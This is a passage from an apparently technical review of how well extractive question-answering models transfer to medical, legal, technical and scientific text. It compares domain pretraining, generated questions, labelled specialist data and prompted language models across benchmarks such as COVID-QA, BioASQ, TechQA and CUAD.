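Pan and colleagues favour entity recognition because it beat the baseline on three of the four sets, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Sampling error for sets of this size is roughly ±0.8 to ±1.9 points, so the gains could be due to chance. Entity-recognition data is also labelled, and many answers are names, so training on it could teach a model where an answer should end as well as what specialist words mean. On a question about RNA, the model with this training returned "ribose", while the one pretrained on unlabelled text returned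 "ribose, whereas the sugar in DNA is deoxyribose". Pan and colleagues chose that example to illustrate their method's successes, so it does not show how common the difference is.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with RoBERTa-large. They trained the baseline on SQuAD 2.0 and then on Natural Questions. Pretraining on coronavirus articles raised its F1 on COVID-QA from 59.4 to 60.2, but the test set had only 203 questions, so sampling error is close to ±4 points.

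### BioBERT and other models that also trained on specialist questions

BioBERT is the best-known model made by in-domain pretraining. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining on PubMed abstracts and, in some versions, full-text articles as well. They kept BERT's vocabulary, although it splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces.

The BioBERT paper tested question answering on BioASQ questions that ask for a name or quantity. Both BERT and BioBERT were trained on SQuAD and then on 327 to 618 BioASQ questions, depending on the year of the challenge. Both models had therefore learned from the specialist annotators' answers, so the comparison does not measure the zero-shot gap.

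On 472 test questions from three years, BERT's first answer was correct for 33.3% and BioBERT's for 38.8%, a difference of 26 questions. Lee and colleagues report a larger improvement in their abstract, 12.24 points in mean reciprocal rank, which gives full marks for a correct answer ranked first, half for one ranked second, and so on. That improvement is over the best earlier systems, which BERT had already beaten by 7.0 points, so biomedical pretraining accounts for the other 5.2.

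Examples in the BioBERT paper suggest that some of the gain over BERT comes from returning complete names. Asked which bacteria cause erythrasma, a skin infection, BERT returned "Corynebacterium" and BioBERT returned "Corynebacterium minutissimum". BERT found the right place in the text but returned only the first word of the name.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons on COVID-QA, TechQA and CUAD. In each row below, both models were also trained on labelled questions from the test field.

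| Test set | Starting model | Specialist text added | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | BERT-base | PubMed abstracts | First answer correct | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| COVID-QA | BERT-base | PubMed abstracts | F1 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| COVID-QA | RoBERTa-base | Articles written by a language model | F1 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| TechQA, answerable questions | RoBERTa-large | IBM support documents | F1 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
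| CUAD | RoBERTa-base | Contracts | AUPR | 42.6 | 45.2 |

The COVID-QA figures come from Sengupta, Heaton and colleagues (2023), in *TOP-Training*. For their own method, in the third row, they listed some 47,000 specialist terms from COVID-QA and prompted Galactica, a text-generating model pretrained on scientific literature, to write an article about each. They then pretrained RoBERTa on these articles. Pretraining on Wikipedia pages about the same terms raised RoBERTa's F1 to 68.3, about half the gain from the generated articles.

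Their other comparisons suggest that medical text may not be what these models lack most. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about ten times as much general text as BERT, beat BERT by 7.4 points on COVID-QA without medical pretraining, more than the 5.7 points BioBERT gained from PubMed. LUKE, an encoder with extra training on Wikipedia's named entities, scored 68.2, close to PubMedBERT's 68.5. Further pretraining on coronavirus articles lowered SciBERT's score from 65.6 to 63.6.

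In *Multi-Stage Pre-training for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa on 306 million tokens of support documents, which raised F1 on TechQA by only 0.2 points. RoBERTa's vocabulary covered technical terms poorly. It had no single token for 19.8% of the words in these documents, compared with 8.1% in Wikipedia. Adding 10,000 technical words to the vocabulary raised F1 by another 1.7 points, but scores varied by about as much between training runs.

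Hendrycks and colleagues got their gain of 2.6 points on CUAD by pretraining on about 8 gigabytes of contracts. The scores are in AUPR, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Switching to a larger general model helped more, as RoBERTa-large scored 48.2 without any legal pretraining. *FastDoc* (2023) reports that another RoBERTa model with legal pretraining scored 42.9, almost the same as ordinary RoBERTa-base.

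### Generating questions from specialist documents

In-domain pretraining gives a model no practice at finding answers in specialist text. Generated questions provide that practice without any work by specialist annotators.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues used SQuAD to train BART, a text-generating model, to write questions about a passage as SQuAD's crowdworkers had done. Given a passage, the model outputs the sentence that contains an answer, the answer itself and a matching question. The trained model then wrote five question-answer pairs for each of 1.8 million passages from coronavirus articles. From a passage on symptoms, for example, it produced "What are the most common symptoms of COVID-19?" with the answer "fever, fatigue, dry cough, anorexia, and dyspnea".

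The researchers discarded pairs whose answer was not in the passage, which left about 7.9 million. They then ran a question-answering model on each remaining question and kept a pair only if the model scored its best answer span well above "no answer". About 380,000 pairs, or one in twenty, passed. This filter removes questions that make no sense, but probably also many that the existing model finds difficult, and training on those might have helped it most.

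Training on these pairs after SQuAD and before Natural Questions raised F1 on the 203 development questions from 60.2 to 62.8, compared with a gain of 0.8 from unlabelled text. On the other 1,816 COVID-QA questions, the two methods together raised F1 from 62.7 to 64.7 and exact match from 34.7 to 37.2. The generator had learned from SQuAD what an answer looks like, so the gain is unlikely to come from learning the biomedical annotators' conventions. It suggests instead that practice on coronavirus articles helped, though by only two F1 points.

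The same questions improved the search for passages much more. Gangi Reddy and colleagues used them to train a system that searches the whole collection of articles for relevant passages. The share of questions with an answer in the system's top 20 passages rose from 13.8% to 34.8%. Unfamiliar language seems to hinder finding the right article more than marking a span in it.

Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues made training examples from the headed sections of IBM's support documents, so they needed no question generator. They used the section describing a problem as the question, the section describing its solution as the answer, and the rest of the document as the context. This gave them 115,000 examples, and they paired each question with ten other documents in which the model should find no answer. F1 on TechQA's answerable questions rose by 2.8 points, from 36.9 to 39.7, compared with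 a gain of 0.2 from the unlabelled text. These examples also teach the model to mark long answers and reject irrelevant documents, so the gain cannot be attributed to technical language alone.

### Fill-in-the-blank questions and eight examples

Dua and colleagues, who also proposed a test for the type of dataset shift, tested generated questions on more fields. Their system searches for passages and writes its answers, so its scores are not comparable with those of a model that marks a span in one given document. Its errors can also come from the search. In about 65% of the errors they checked by hand, the retrieved passage contained the words of the answer but did not answer the question.

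The system's original training data were mainly Natural Questions. The researchers added questions from the new field in three ways:

- They blanked out a name or term in a sentence from the new field, to make a fill-in-the-blank question.
- They ran a question generator trained on general data.
- They gave a language model with 540 billion parameters eight examples from the target dataset, had it write one-sentence summaries of new passages, and blanked out a term in each.

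The table gives the F1 of the written answers.

| Dataset | No added questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Question generator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 45.4 | 49.4 | 46.4 | 50.6 |
| CliCR | 6.1 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| Quasar-S (software) | 10.2 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 34.2 |
| NewsQA | 18.6 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 23.4 |

The fill-in-the-blank method raised the BioASQ score by 4 points but the CliCR score by little more than one. CliCR's questions are also fill-in-the-blank sentences, so matching the form of the questions was not enough for a large gain. The eight-example method tripled the CliCR score and added 24 points on Quasar-S. But the eight examples are labelled, and they show the language model what kind of fact the target questions ask about. The language model also has far more general knowledge than the system it helps to train. The gain could therefore come from better summaries,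 a closer match to the expected answers, or both.

Dua and colleagues separated the two influences slightly better by taking passages from the same source each time and varying how they chose the terms to blank out for BioASQ. Random terms gave an F1 of 33.5, an equal number of each type of term gave 39.1, and terms that matched the answers in BioASQ's own training set gave 41.3. The kind of answer the model practised on thus made a difference of up to 7.8 points.

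In the same experiment, they replaced the answer-writing model, which had been pretrained on web pages, with one pretrained on PubMed articles. The PubMed model scored 2 to 5 points lower for three of the four ways of choosing terms, and the same when terms were chosen at random. The passages came from Wikipedia, and a model pretrained only on PubMed had been trained on less text of that kind, so its lower scores are weak evidence against missing medical knowledge as a cause of errors on medical articles.

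### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved mostly to text-generating models and longer inputs. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) matched the added text to the test as closely as possible by continuing to train two small instruction-following models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, on the test documents themselves, without the questions. Ordinary training to predict the next word can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they also turned sentences into instruction-and-reply tasks, such as filling in a missing phrase.

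The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. On RepliQA, a set of questions about news articles, the best adapted version of Llama scored 38.6, up from 34.7, and the best version of Qwen scored 31.9, up from 28.7. On questions about scientific papers, the best gains were 0.6 and 1.4 points. Eight of the 32 adapted versions scored lower than the model they started from, and one fell to 0.2 after next-word training. Each figure comes from a single run. Even training on the exact documents added at most about 4 points for these models, although larger ones may behave differently.

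An experiment in Russian law measured both language prediction and span extraction. In *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of an encoder model on 304,382 legislative documents. The model uses the ModernBERT design, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT. The adapted model was better at predicting hidden tokens in court decisions, with average loss falling from 0.775 to 0.665 on short inputs and from 0.515 to 0.449 on the longest.

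The adapted model was no better than the original at marking legal entities. After both had trained on the same 65,382 labelled texts, the original scored an F1 of 0.99852 and the adapted model 0.99820. The test could hardly have shown a gain, because the original was already almost perfect and 99.95% of the test spans also occurred, with the same label, in the training texts. Marking entities is also easier than finding the answer to a question, so this result is weak evidence about legal question answering.

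### How much of the gap unlabelled text closes

Only the experiments without labelled specialist questions directly show how much lost accuracy unlabelled text and generated questions can recover, and their encoder models date from 2022 or earlier. Pan and colleagues raised the score on COVID-QA from 42.0 to 47.2, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the 67.4 that RoBERTa-base reached after training on COVID-QA's own questions. The gain is about a ninth of the distance to a typical SQuAD score of 90, but that score may be out of reach on COVID-QA because it has only one reference answer per question. Gangi Reddy and colleagues' gain of 0.8 points closes almost none of the gap to 67.4, and their generated questions add only a little more. The available gains for contracts (2.6 points) and support documents (0.2 points) come from models trained on labelled specialist questions.

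These figures probably understate how much specialist language matters. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict hidden tokens makes poor use of a large collection of contracts, so a better method might improve accuracy more with the same text. A tenfold increase in general text also improved the accuracy of BERT's successor on COVID-QA, perhaps partly by teaching it scientific words.

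Even so, comparing the two zero-shot baselines suggests that much of the loss has another cause. Pan and colleagues' SQuAD-trained RoBERTa scored 42.0 on COVID-QA, while Gangi Reddy and colleagues' baseline, also without specialist training, scored 62.7 on nine tenths of the same questions. The second model was larger, but size probably explains little of the difference, because BERT-large scored only one point higher than BERT-base on COVID-QA in the SQuAD-only tests in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*. A more likely reason is that Gangi Reddy and colleagues' model had trained on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and on Natural Questions, whose source documents are whole Wikipedia pages. It also subtracted each window's "no answer" score from the scores of its spans, which makes candidates from different parts of a long article easier to compare.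 The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the 20-point difference to any one of these changes, but it is four times the largest zero-shot gain from unlabelled text.

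## Experiments that add labelled specialist questions

Training on unlabelled text recovered at most about five F1 points on COVID-QA. Labelled questions could recover more, because they show a model both the specialist text and the spans that specialists mark in it. But some of the loss may remain after any training. If two experts mark different answers to the same question in the same article, a model cannot match both. A low zero-shot score therefore suggests a lack of training only if a model trained on questions from the field, or a human expert, does much better on the same test under the same scoring.

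For TechQA, one study reports scores before and after training, along with an expert score. COVID-QA and BioASQ have scores before and after training but no expert score to compare them with. For CUAD, the scores before and after training use different measures. The trained models all date from 2022 or earlier.

### COVID-QA

Möller and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD, tested it on COVID-QA, and then trained it further on questions from COVID-QA. For this further training they used five-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Each model therefore trained on about 1,600 specialist questions.

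| Training | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 21.8 | 49.4 |
| SQuAD, then COVID-QA | 25.9 | 59.5 |

The gain of 10 F1 points closes a quarter of the gap to 90, a typical SQuAD score. Most of the gain comes from answers that still don't match the reference exactly, whose average F1 rose from 35 to 45. Either longer spans or finding the right sentence more often could explain this rise.

These scores are hard to combine across studies. Sengupta and colleagues' SQuAD-trained RoBERTa had an EM of 21.9, almost the same as Möller and colleagues' model, but its F1 was nine points lower. After training on COVID-QA, RoBERTa-base reached an F1 of 67.4 in *TOP-Training*, eight points higher than Möller and colleagues' model. Subtracting the lowest F1 before this training from the highest F1 after it would give a gain of about 27 points, more than half of the distance from the lowest score to 90. Some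 of that gain would come from differences in method.

Results also vary with the choice of test questions. On a Hugging Face model page, exact match (EM) scores for an early version of the data range from 12.3 to 23.4 across the five parts.

Nguyen and colleagues got an F1 of 72.4 with Möller and colleagues' released model, but that score may overstate what training can achieve because the model may have trained on some of the test questions. Its EM of 46.2, compared with 25.9 in cross-validation, makes such overlap more likely.

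Nobody knows how high an expert would score, because each question has only one annotation. Möller and colleagues suspect that the lack of alternative answers, long documents and more complex questions lower the scores. Their trained model is still 30 points short of 90, and it is unclear from the data how much of that gap a better model could close.

### BioASQ

Wiese, Weissenborn and Neves (2017), in *Neural Domain Adaptation for Biomedical Question Answering*, tested whether training on SQuAD helps when specialist questions are scarce. They had 413 factoid and 486 list questions. Their model, FastQA, is a recurrent network that predates BERT. They report mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the five highest-ranked answers for factoid questions, and F1 over the list items for list questions.

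| Training | Factoid MRR | List F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ only | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| SQuAD only | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| SQuAD, then BioASQ | 24.6 | 23.6 |
| SQuAD, then BioASQ, without word vectors from PubMed | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| SQuAD, then BioASQ, with a penalty for forgetting SQuAD | 26.2 | 21.1 |

On factoid questions, training on SQuAD alone worked slightly better than training on the few hundred biomedical questions alone, and training on both worked best. On list questions, adding the specialist labels nearly tripled the score. SQuAD has no questions with several answers, so much of that gain must come from learning to give a new form of answer. The last row fits this explanation, since the penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the SQuAD-trained version helped with single answers but hurt with lists.

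These figures are MRR scores, so they are not directly comparable with the F1 of 66.6 that BERT-large scored on BioASQ in the 2019 competition. The highest possible MRR is also only about 65, because about 35% of the factoid questions have no answer that appears word for word in the supplied text.

The official scoring also marks some correct answers as wrong. Wiese and colleagues read their model's answers to 33 factoid questions. The official method had marked four of the answers correct, but they judged ten of the other 29 to be correct too, such as "tafazzin" where the reference was "Tafazzin (TAZ) gene". Eight of the remaining answers were of the wrong type. For example, when asked which yeast chromosome holds a cluster of genes, the model named the species of yeast.

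According to *How to Pre-Train Your Model?* (2019), systems in the BioASQ challenge have trained on SQuAD first since the 2017 round. The number of specialist questions has stayed small. In *External features enriched model for biomedical question answering*, Xu, Rong and colleagues (2021) list 619 factoid training questions for 2018 and 941 for 2020. They report an MRR of 48.0 for a Google system and 32.5 for a Fudan system on the 2019 test. These scores don't separate the effect of the labelled questions from the effect of better pretraining.

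### TechQA

Chakravarti and colleagues trained BERT-large on general questions and tested it on TechQA before and after further training on TechQA's 600 training questions. The scores below measure character overlap on the 160 answerable development questions, so they cannot be compared with the word-based F1 scores in Sengupta and colleagues' tests.

| General training data | Before TechQA training | After TechQA training | After, best of five answers |
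|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 35.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, then Natural Questions | 5.3 | 34.7 | 50.5 |

Agreement between two annotators was 76.3. Training on 600 labelled questions closed about 41% of the gap between the starting score and that level for the model that had also trained on Natural Questions, but 26% for the model previously trained only on SQuAD. The same specialist labels thus helped more after training on general data with real users' questions and long documents, which means that part of what a SQuAD-trained model lacks is not specialist knowledge.

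When training on TechQA, Chakravarti and colleagues also put the document's title at the start of every window and changed the proportion of windows without an answer, so the gain does not come from the labels alone.

The last column gives credit for the best of the model's five highest-ranked answers. In the second row, this score is 16 points higher than the score for the first answer alone, so the model often ranked a worse span above a good one. Each question comes with 50 documents, at most one of which contains the answer. The annotators had an easier task because they could see the accepted forum reply and the document it linked to. Their agreement is a fair upper limit for marking a span, but it is weak evidence of how often a person would pick the right document out of 50.

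Zhang and colleagues made a training set of the same 600 questions ten times larger by dropping words from the questions and passages, shortening the questions and repeating examples. F1 on answerable questions rose from 39.7 to 40.6, less than the variation between training runs. On the hidden test set, their best model scored 32.1, compared with 29.3 for plain RoBERTa-large. *Technical Question Answering across Tasks and Domains* (2020) attributes these results to the small dataset and the low overlap between questions and answers.

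### Contracts and the amount of training data

Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on different numbers of labelled contracts from CUAD and measured its AUPR, a summary of precision and recall. They kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so that models with less data did not also get less training. AUPR was 27.6 with a tenth of the training contracts (about 41, with perhaps a thousand marked clauses) and 42.6 with all 408 or so. The score was still rising steeply, so a thousand clauses are not enough to teach this task.

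The choice of model mattered about as much. With all the training data, AUPR ranged from 32.3 for BERT-large to 48.2 for RoBERTa-large. DeBERTa-xlarge, the best model on precision, scored close to 100 on some types of clause but only about 20 on others, so legal language cannot be uniformly difficult.

There is no AUPR for a SQuAD-trained model that was not trained on contracts, so the gain from the first labels is unknown. The nearest comparison in F1 is in *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a set of legal language tests. It simplifies CUAD by giving the model a single paragraph, removing questions without an answer and dropping answers longer than 128 words. Seven encoder models trained on 5,200 of these examples still scored about 10 to 20 F1, and none produced an exact match.

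It would be tempting to conclude that CUAD is simply too hard or too noisy, but the zero is suspicious. Sengupta and colleagues' BERT had never trained on a contract, and it matched roughly 8% of the answerable questions exactly while reading whole contracts. A model with legal training and one paragraph to search should do better, so something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues' results point the same way. At one confidence threshold, DeBERTa-xlarge found 80% of the clauses, and 44% of the spans it marked were correct. Their rule for a match requires an overlap J of at least 0.5, the shared words divided by all the distinct words, and

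F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

so every match has an F1 of at least about 0.67.

CUAD's labels are noisy. Chalkidis and colleagues found that annotators marked the parties to a contract sometimes by company name, sometimes by a role such as "Franchisee", and sometimes by a whole phrase that defines the term. Some reference answers are blanks where the filing had removed a name. The annotators followed more than 100 pages of rules, which a model has to learn from examples. Three people checked each label, but they reviewed an existing answer instead of giving their own, so their checks provide no expert score to compare with a model's.

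The 2025 tests by Liu and colleagues used prompted models, so they do not show what more labelled contracts would add to an encoder.

### Clinical notes

Medicine has one very large extractive dataset, emrQA, with more than a million questions about patients' notes. Its makers used existing expert annotations to fill in 80 question templates about medication and 139 about relations between conditions, tests and treatments. Each answer is the line of the note that contains the annotated term.

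Yue and colleagues found that DocReader, the older system in their tests, did about as well when trained on 20% of the medication questions or 5% of the relation questions as on all of them. Each sample still had around 31,000 questions and covered every training note. The result shows that repeated templates are redundant, but it doesn't show that a few hundred questions would be enough.

Medical experts also answered 50 questions from each part, and Yue and colleagues compared their answers with emrQA's.

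| Part of emrQA | Experts' F1 | DocReader's F1 | ClinicalBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 74.7 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Relations | 95.4 | 94.9 | 93.1 |

A trained model therefore has almost no room to improve on either part. The medication score is low because many notes break sentences across lines, so the reference answers begin or end mid-sentence. Yue and colleagues examined 100 of DocReader's errors and found that about 90% came from flaws in the dataset or from answers that held the key information but began or ended at a different point from the reference. Missing medical knowledge may have caused 2%.

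But scores fell on the experts' 50 new questions about notes from another collection, to 53.3 overall for DocReader and 60.2 for ClinicalBERT. Training on specialist questions can therefore still leave a large gap if those questions come from a few templates. Part of the fall may also be due to how answers were marked, since the experts chose their own spans and emrQA uses whole lines.

### Scientific papers and what the extra training changes

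Tahri, Tannier and Haouat (2022), in *On the portability of extractive Question-Answering systems on scientific papers*, compared the answers of trained and zero-shot models. They used QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers, and kept the half that can be answered with a span of text. A search model first picked paragraphs, a second model re-ranked them, and a reader trained on SQuAD or similar data marked the answer.

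Training the readers on QASPER, which has more than 1,000 suitable questions, raised F1 by 3.7 to 5.5 points when the system read one re-ranked paragraph. RoBERTa-base, for example, went from 22.1 to 26.0. Adding the re-ranking model to find the right paragraph had raised zero-shot scores by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the gain from the expert annotations, even though that model was trained only on general web searches and had no scientific labels.

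They then checked the improved answers from Longformer, an encoder that accepts long inputs. Of these, 36% without re-ranking and 44% with it were just the old answer with more text around it. This suggests that, where the model had already found the right place, it was learning a different rule for what counts as an answer.

Tahri and colleagues doubt that a company should pay experts for such gains, since a reader who sees the short answer in its paragraph can read the rest. Their own examples make this less convincing. For a question about the margin by which a system had beaten earlier ones, the zero-shot model returned the figures for one test, while the trained model also named the measures and gave the figures for a second test. For a question about which datasets a paper used, the zero-shot model returned one and the trained model returned both, so a reader who trusted the zero-shot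 answer would be misled.

They describe three obstacles to using these systems in industry. Public datasets seldom contain the questions that experts ask, and labelling new ones is expensive. Developers have little guidance on which model suits which data. F1 does not measure whether an answer helped the user.

### Dividing the loss

Only the TechQA results allow the shortfall in accuracy to be roughly divided on a single measure. Before training on labelled specialist questions, the model trained on Natural Questions scores 95 points below a perfect score. Adding the labelled questions recovers 29 of those points. Another 24 lie above the level at which annotators agree, so a model can't fairly be expected to gain them. The remaining 42 come from a combination of missing training, the search through 50 documents and the limits of a 2019 model.

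On COVID-QA, the SQuAD-trained model falls 40 points short of 90. Training on labelled specialist questions recovers 10 of those points, or perhaps 20 or more with better methods. If QASPER is a guide, about two fifths of the improved answers would be longer versions of answers the model already gave. Much of the BioASQ gain on list questions also comes from changes in the form of the answers. The gain on factoid questions is small, and scoring by string matching makes it hard to see.

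Training on between a few hundred and 1,600 labelled questions clearly improved accuracy on COVID-QA, BioASQ and TechQA, but none of those studies tried smaller or larger amounts, so it is unknown where the gains level off. On CUAD, the gains had not levelled off at 408 contracts. CUAD's rules for answers are too detailed to learn from a few examples, and its accuracy loss cannot be broken into parts without an expert score or a zero-shot AUPR.

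## Tests of prompted general-purpose language models

Few organisations can pay lawyers or doctors to label hundreds of questions, so many developers now skip specialist training. They give a text-generating model the document, the question and an instruction, and use the answer it writes. Such a model has usually processed a great deal of medical and legal text in pretraining. Llama 2, a general model from 2023, was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many as a large scientific collection cited by Sengupta and colleagues. Its developers have not tuned it to give three-word answers like those in SQuAD. It also generates its answer token by token from its whole vocabulary, without scoring start and end positions in the document, so it can write words that the document does not contain.

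Prompted models should lose much less accuracy on specialist sets if encoder models fail mainly because they know too little medicine and law. If the main problem is the conventions for answers, prompted models should lose accuracy too, unless the prompt states those conventions. Awadalla and colleagues found that models given only a few SQuAD examples lost less accuracy on other datasets, which fits either explanation.

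### Four models tested without instructions

In an appendix, Sengupta and colleagues tested four text generators from 2023 and 2024 (Falcon, Platypus, Gemma and Mistral) on the same five datasets as their SQuAD-trained models. For COVID-QA, they used a medical version of Mistral instead of the general one. These are the F1 scores, with RoBERTa's for comparison.

| Model | SQuAD | DuoRC | COVID-QA | CUAD | TechQA |
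|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 28.4 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Platypus | 40.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemma | 17.5 | 10.6 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Mistral | 22.3 | 30.0 | – | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD-trained | 90.0 | 74.4 | 40.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 |

Prompted models score almost the same on medical questions as on general ones. Falcon, Platypus and Gemma average 28.7 on SQuAD and 28.2 on COVID-QA, while RoBERTa drops by 50 points. But the prompted models' gap is small because they do badly on SQuAD, and none of them beats RoBERTa on COVID-QA.

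The test conditions also favour parity. Sengupta and colleagues dropped all unanswerable questions and cut long documents to a passage that contained the answer, so the models did not have to search a long article. The prompt had only the labels "Context", "Question" and "Answer", with no instruction to copy from the text or to be brief. The researchers chose it because Gemma answered in inconsistent formats with its own chat template, which made the answers hard to extract automatically.

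Without an instruction to be brief, a model may answer in a full sentence, and F1 punishes that much more on SQuAD. Suppose the answer has 15 words and includes the whole reference, which has r words. Recall is 1 and precision is r/15, so

F1 = 2r / (15 + r)

A 15-word answer that contains the whole reference gets an F1 of 0.33 if the reference is three words long, as in SQuAD, and 0.97 if it is 14 words long, about the average in COVID-QA. A model that reads medical text much less well than Wikipedia could therefore get the same F1 on both. Exact match, which allows no extra words, fell from 23.6 to 5.3 for Platypus and from 13.3 to 4.1 for Falcon, although longer references are harder to match exactly in any field.

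The prompted models also seem to have failed on CUAD because of answer format. Some CUAD categories ask for a date or the name of the document, and SQuAD-trained BERT seems to have matched 96 CUAD references exactly. No prompted model matched any reference exactly, even with a shortened contract. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that prompted models do better than encoders on CUAD and TechQA, but their scores support this only for the comparison with RoBERTa. BERT scored 15.0 on CUAD, and the much older BiDAF beat every prompted model on both sets.

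The paper attributes the low scores partly to models using words that are not in the document, and it counts how many answers appeared there word for word. Gemma's results undermine this explanation, because about 70% of its SQuAD answers were verbatim, far more than any other model's, yet it had the lowest F1. Platypus had the highest F1, and 29% of its answers were verbatim. A very short output can appear in the document without answering the question, so the count is weak evidence of whether a model found the right place.

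In another test, the researchers asked the models to repeat the context and question exactly. On average, the models reproduced 13% of SQuAD contexts, 2% of film plots and 1% of COVID-QA passages. Length is a simpler explanation for the low COVID-QA score than a weakness on medical text. A model that copies each word correctly 99% of the time would copy a 120-word paragraph without error 30% of the time, and a 580-word plot 0.3% of the time.

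Specialist models showed little advantage over general ones. MedAlpaca, a medical model, had the best COVID-QA score of the prompted models at 39.6, but BioMistral scored 32.9, below Platypus. AdaptLLM, which has legal training, scored 7.4 on CUAD, below both Mistral and Falcon. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of specialist training because the underlying models differ in strength. However, Keng and Sun's more closely matched pair of models also showed no benefit from medical training.

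### Contracts in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested their 19 models under far better conditions. Each prompt contained the whole contract and instructions to act as a junior legal assistant and return only the sentences that addressed the question. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 had the best F1 scores, 64.4 and 64.1, followed by Qwen3 8B in reasoning mode (54.0), Claude Sonnet 4 (52.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (49.7). This F1 is calculated over whole questions, with no credit for returning part of a clause.

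The study's other measure, the Jaccard index J of the words in the answer and the reference, is better for comparing these models with SQuAD-trained ones. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.47 on questions that have an answer. The F1 for any one answer is 2J / (1 + J), which is never less than J. Because this function is concave, the average F1 cannot exceed its value at the average J. GPT-4.1's word F1 must therefore lie between about 47 and 64 out of 100, ignoring repeated words. SQuAD-trained BERT scored 15.0 on what seem to be the same questions.

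Newer models do better still, at least under more lenient scoring. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested five leading commercial models on 24 contracts with 508 labels from lawyers. Without seeing any worked examples, each model had to fill in 26 fields, such as the governing law or the limits on liability, in a single reply with supporting quotations. For the clause fields, an answer counted as correct if it overlapped with the reference span.

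| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract (trained on contracts) | 81.2 | 87.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 77.9 |

The researchers work for Onit, the company that makes Olava Extract, and present its lead as a case for smaller domain-trained models. The lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about seven more labels found out of 508, from a single run with no confidence intervals. Olava Extract's 89,517 training labels also came from a leading general model, so it learned much of how to read contracts from a prompted model's output.

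Some of the remaining errors come from formatting. Lincoln and colleagues did not convert dates or currency amounts to a common form, so a correct date in a different style could count as wrong unless the quoted span matched. Most of the models, including Olava Extract, were weakest on the renewal term and payment frequency, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity rather than to any one model. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a study of GPT-5.2 and other models on all 510 CUAD contracts, uses a judge model instead of word overlap to check whether each extracted clause has the right numbers, dates and exceptions.

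Tests that don't require a model to extract a span give some idea of how well prompted models understand contracts. In ContractNLI, a model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) reports that the best of ten open models, Gemma-4 26B, got 81.2% right with no training on the task, 5.7% below a BERT-based model trained on it. This gap is small compared with the losses of SQuAD-trained models on CUAD.

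Even a model trained on several thousand legal labels can answer when a contract has no relevant clause, as prompted models do. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) tested a public RoBERTa-base model trained on CUAD's own questions, with thresholds meant to find 90% of the clauses. The model found 82.2% and answered 45.4% of the questions that had no relevant clause, close to the rate implied by Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. Only a fifth of the 30,464 strings it returned matched a reference. These figures describe one setting, and a higher threshold would reduce false answers but miss more clauses.

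### Copying a passage word for word

A lawyer who needs the text of a clause cannot use a paraphrase, and prompted models do not copy reliably. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ways of getting a span out of one:

- The model rewrites the whole document with tags around the answer, and any slip in the copy breaks the alignment.
- It writes out only the answer, which a program then looks up in the document. This fails if the model has corrected a typo, a capital letter or a factual error, and it is ambiguous if the same words occur twice.
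- It gives the positions of the first and last characters, but language models count badly, so the positions are guesses.

Strong models also make errors when extracting text. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-5 completed more than 90% of the passage-finding tasks but sometimes returned sentences that were not adjacent in the source. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of extracting factual statements from criminal-court opinions, reports occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. Its method includes an added step that aligns the output with the original.

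Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured copying on its own. For scientific articles, the prompt names the section and gives the opening words of the passage, so the model only has to copy from there and stop in the right place. For contracts, the model must find the requested clauses and return them in JSON, a machine-readable format. The code task adds a short explanation, and the random strings imitate security keys. The table gives exact match, so one wrong character makes an answer wrong.

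| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
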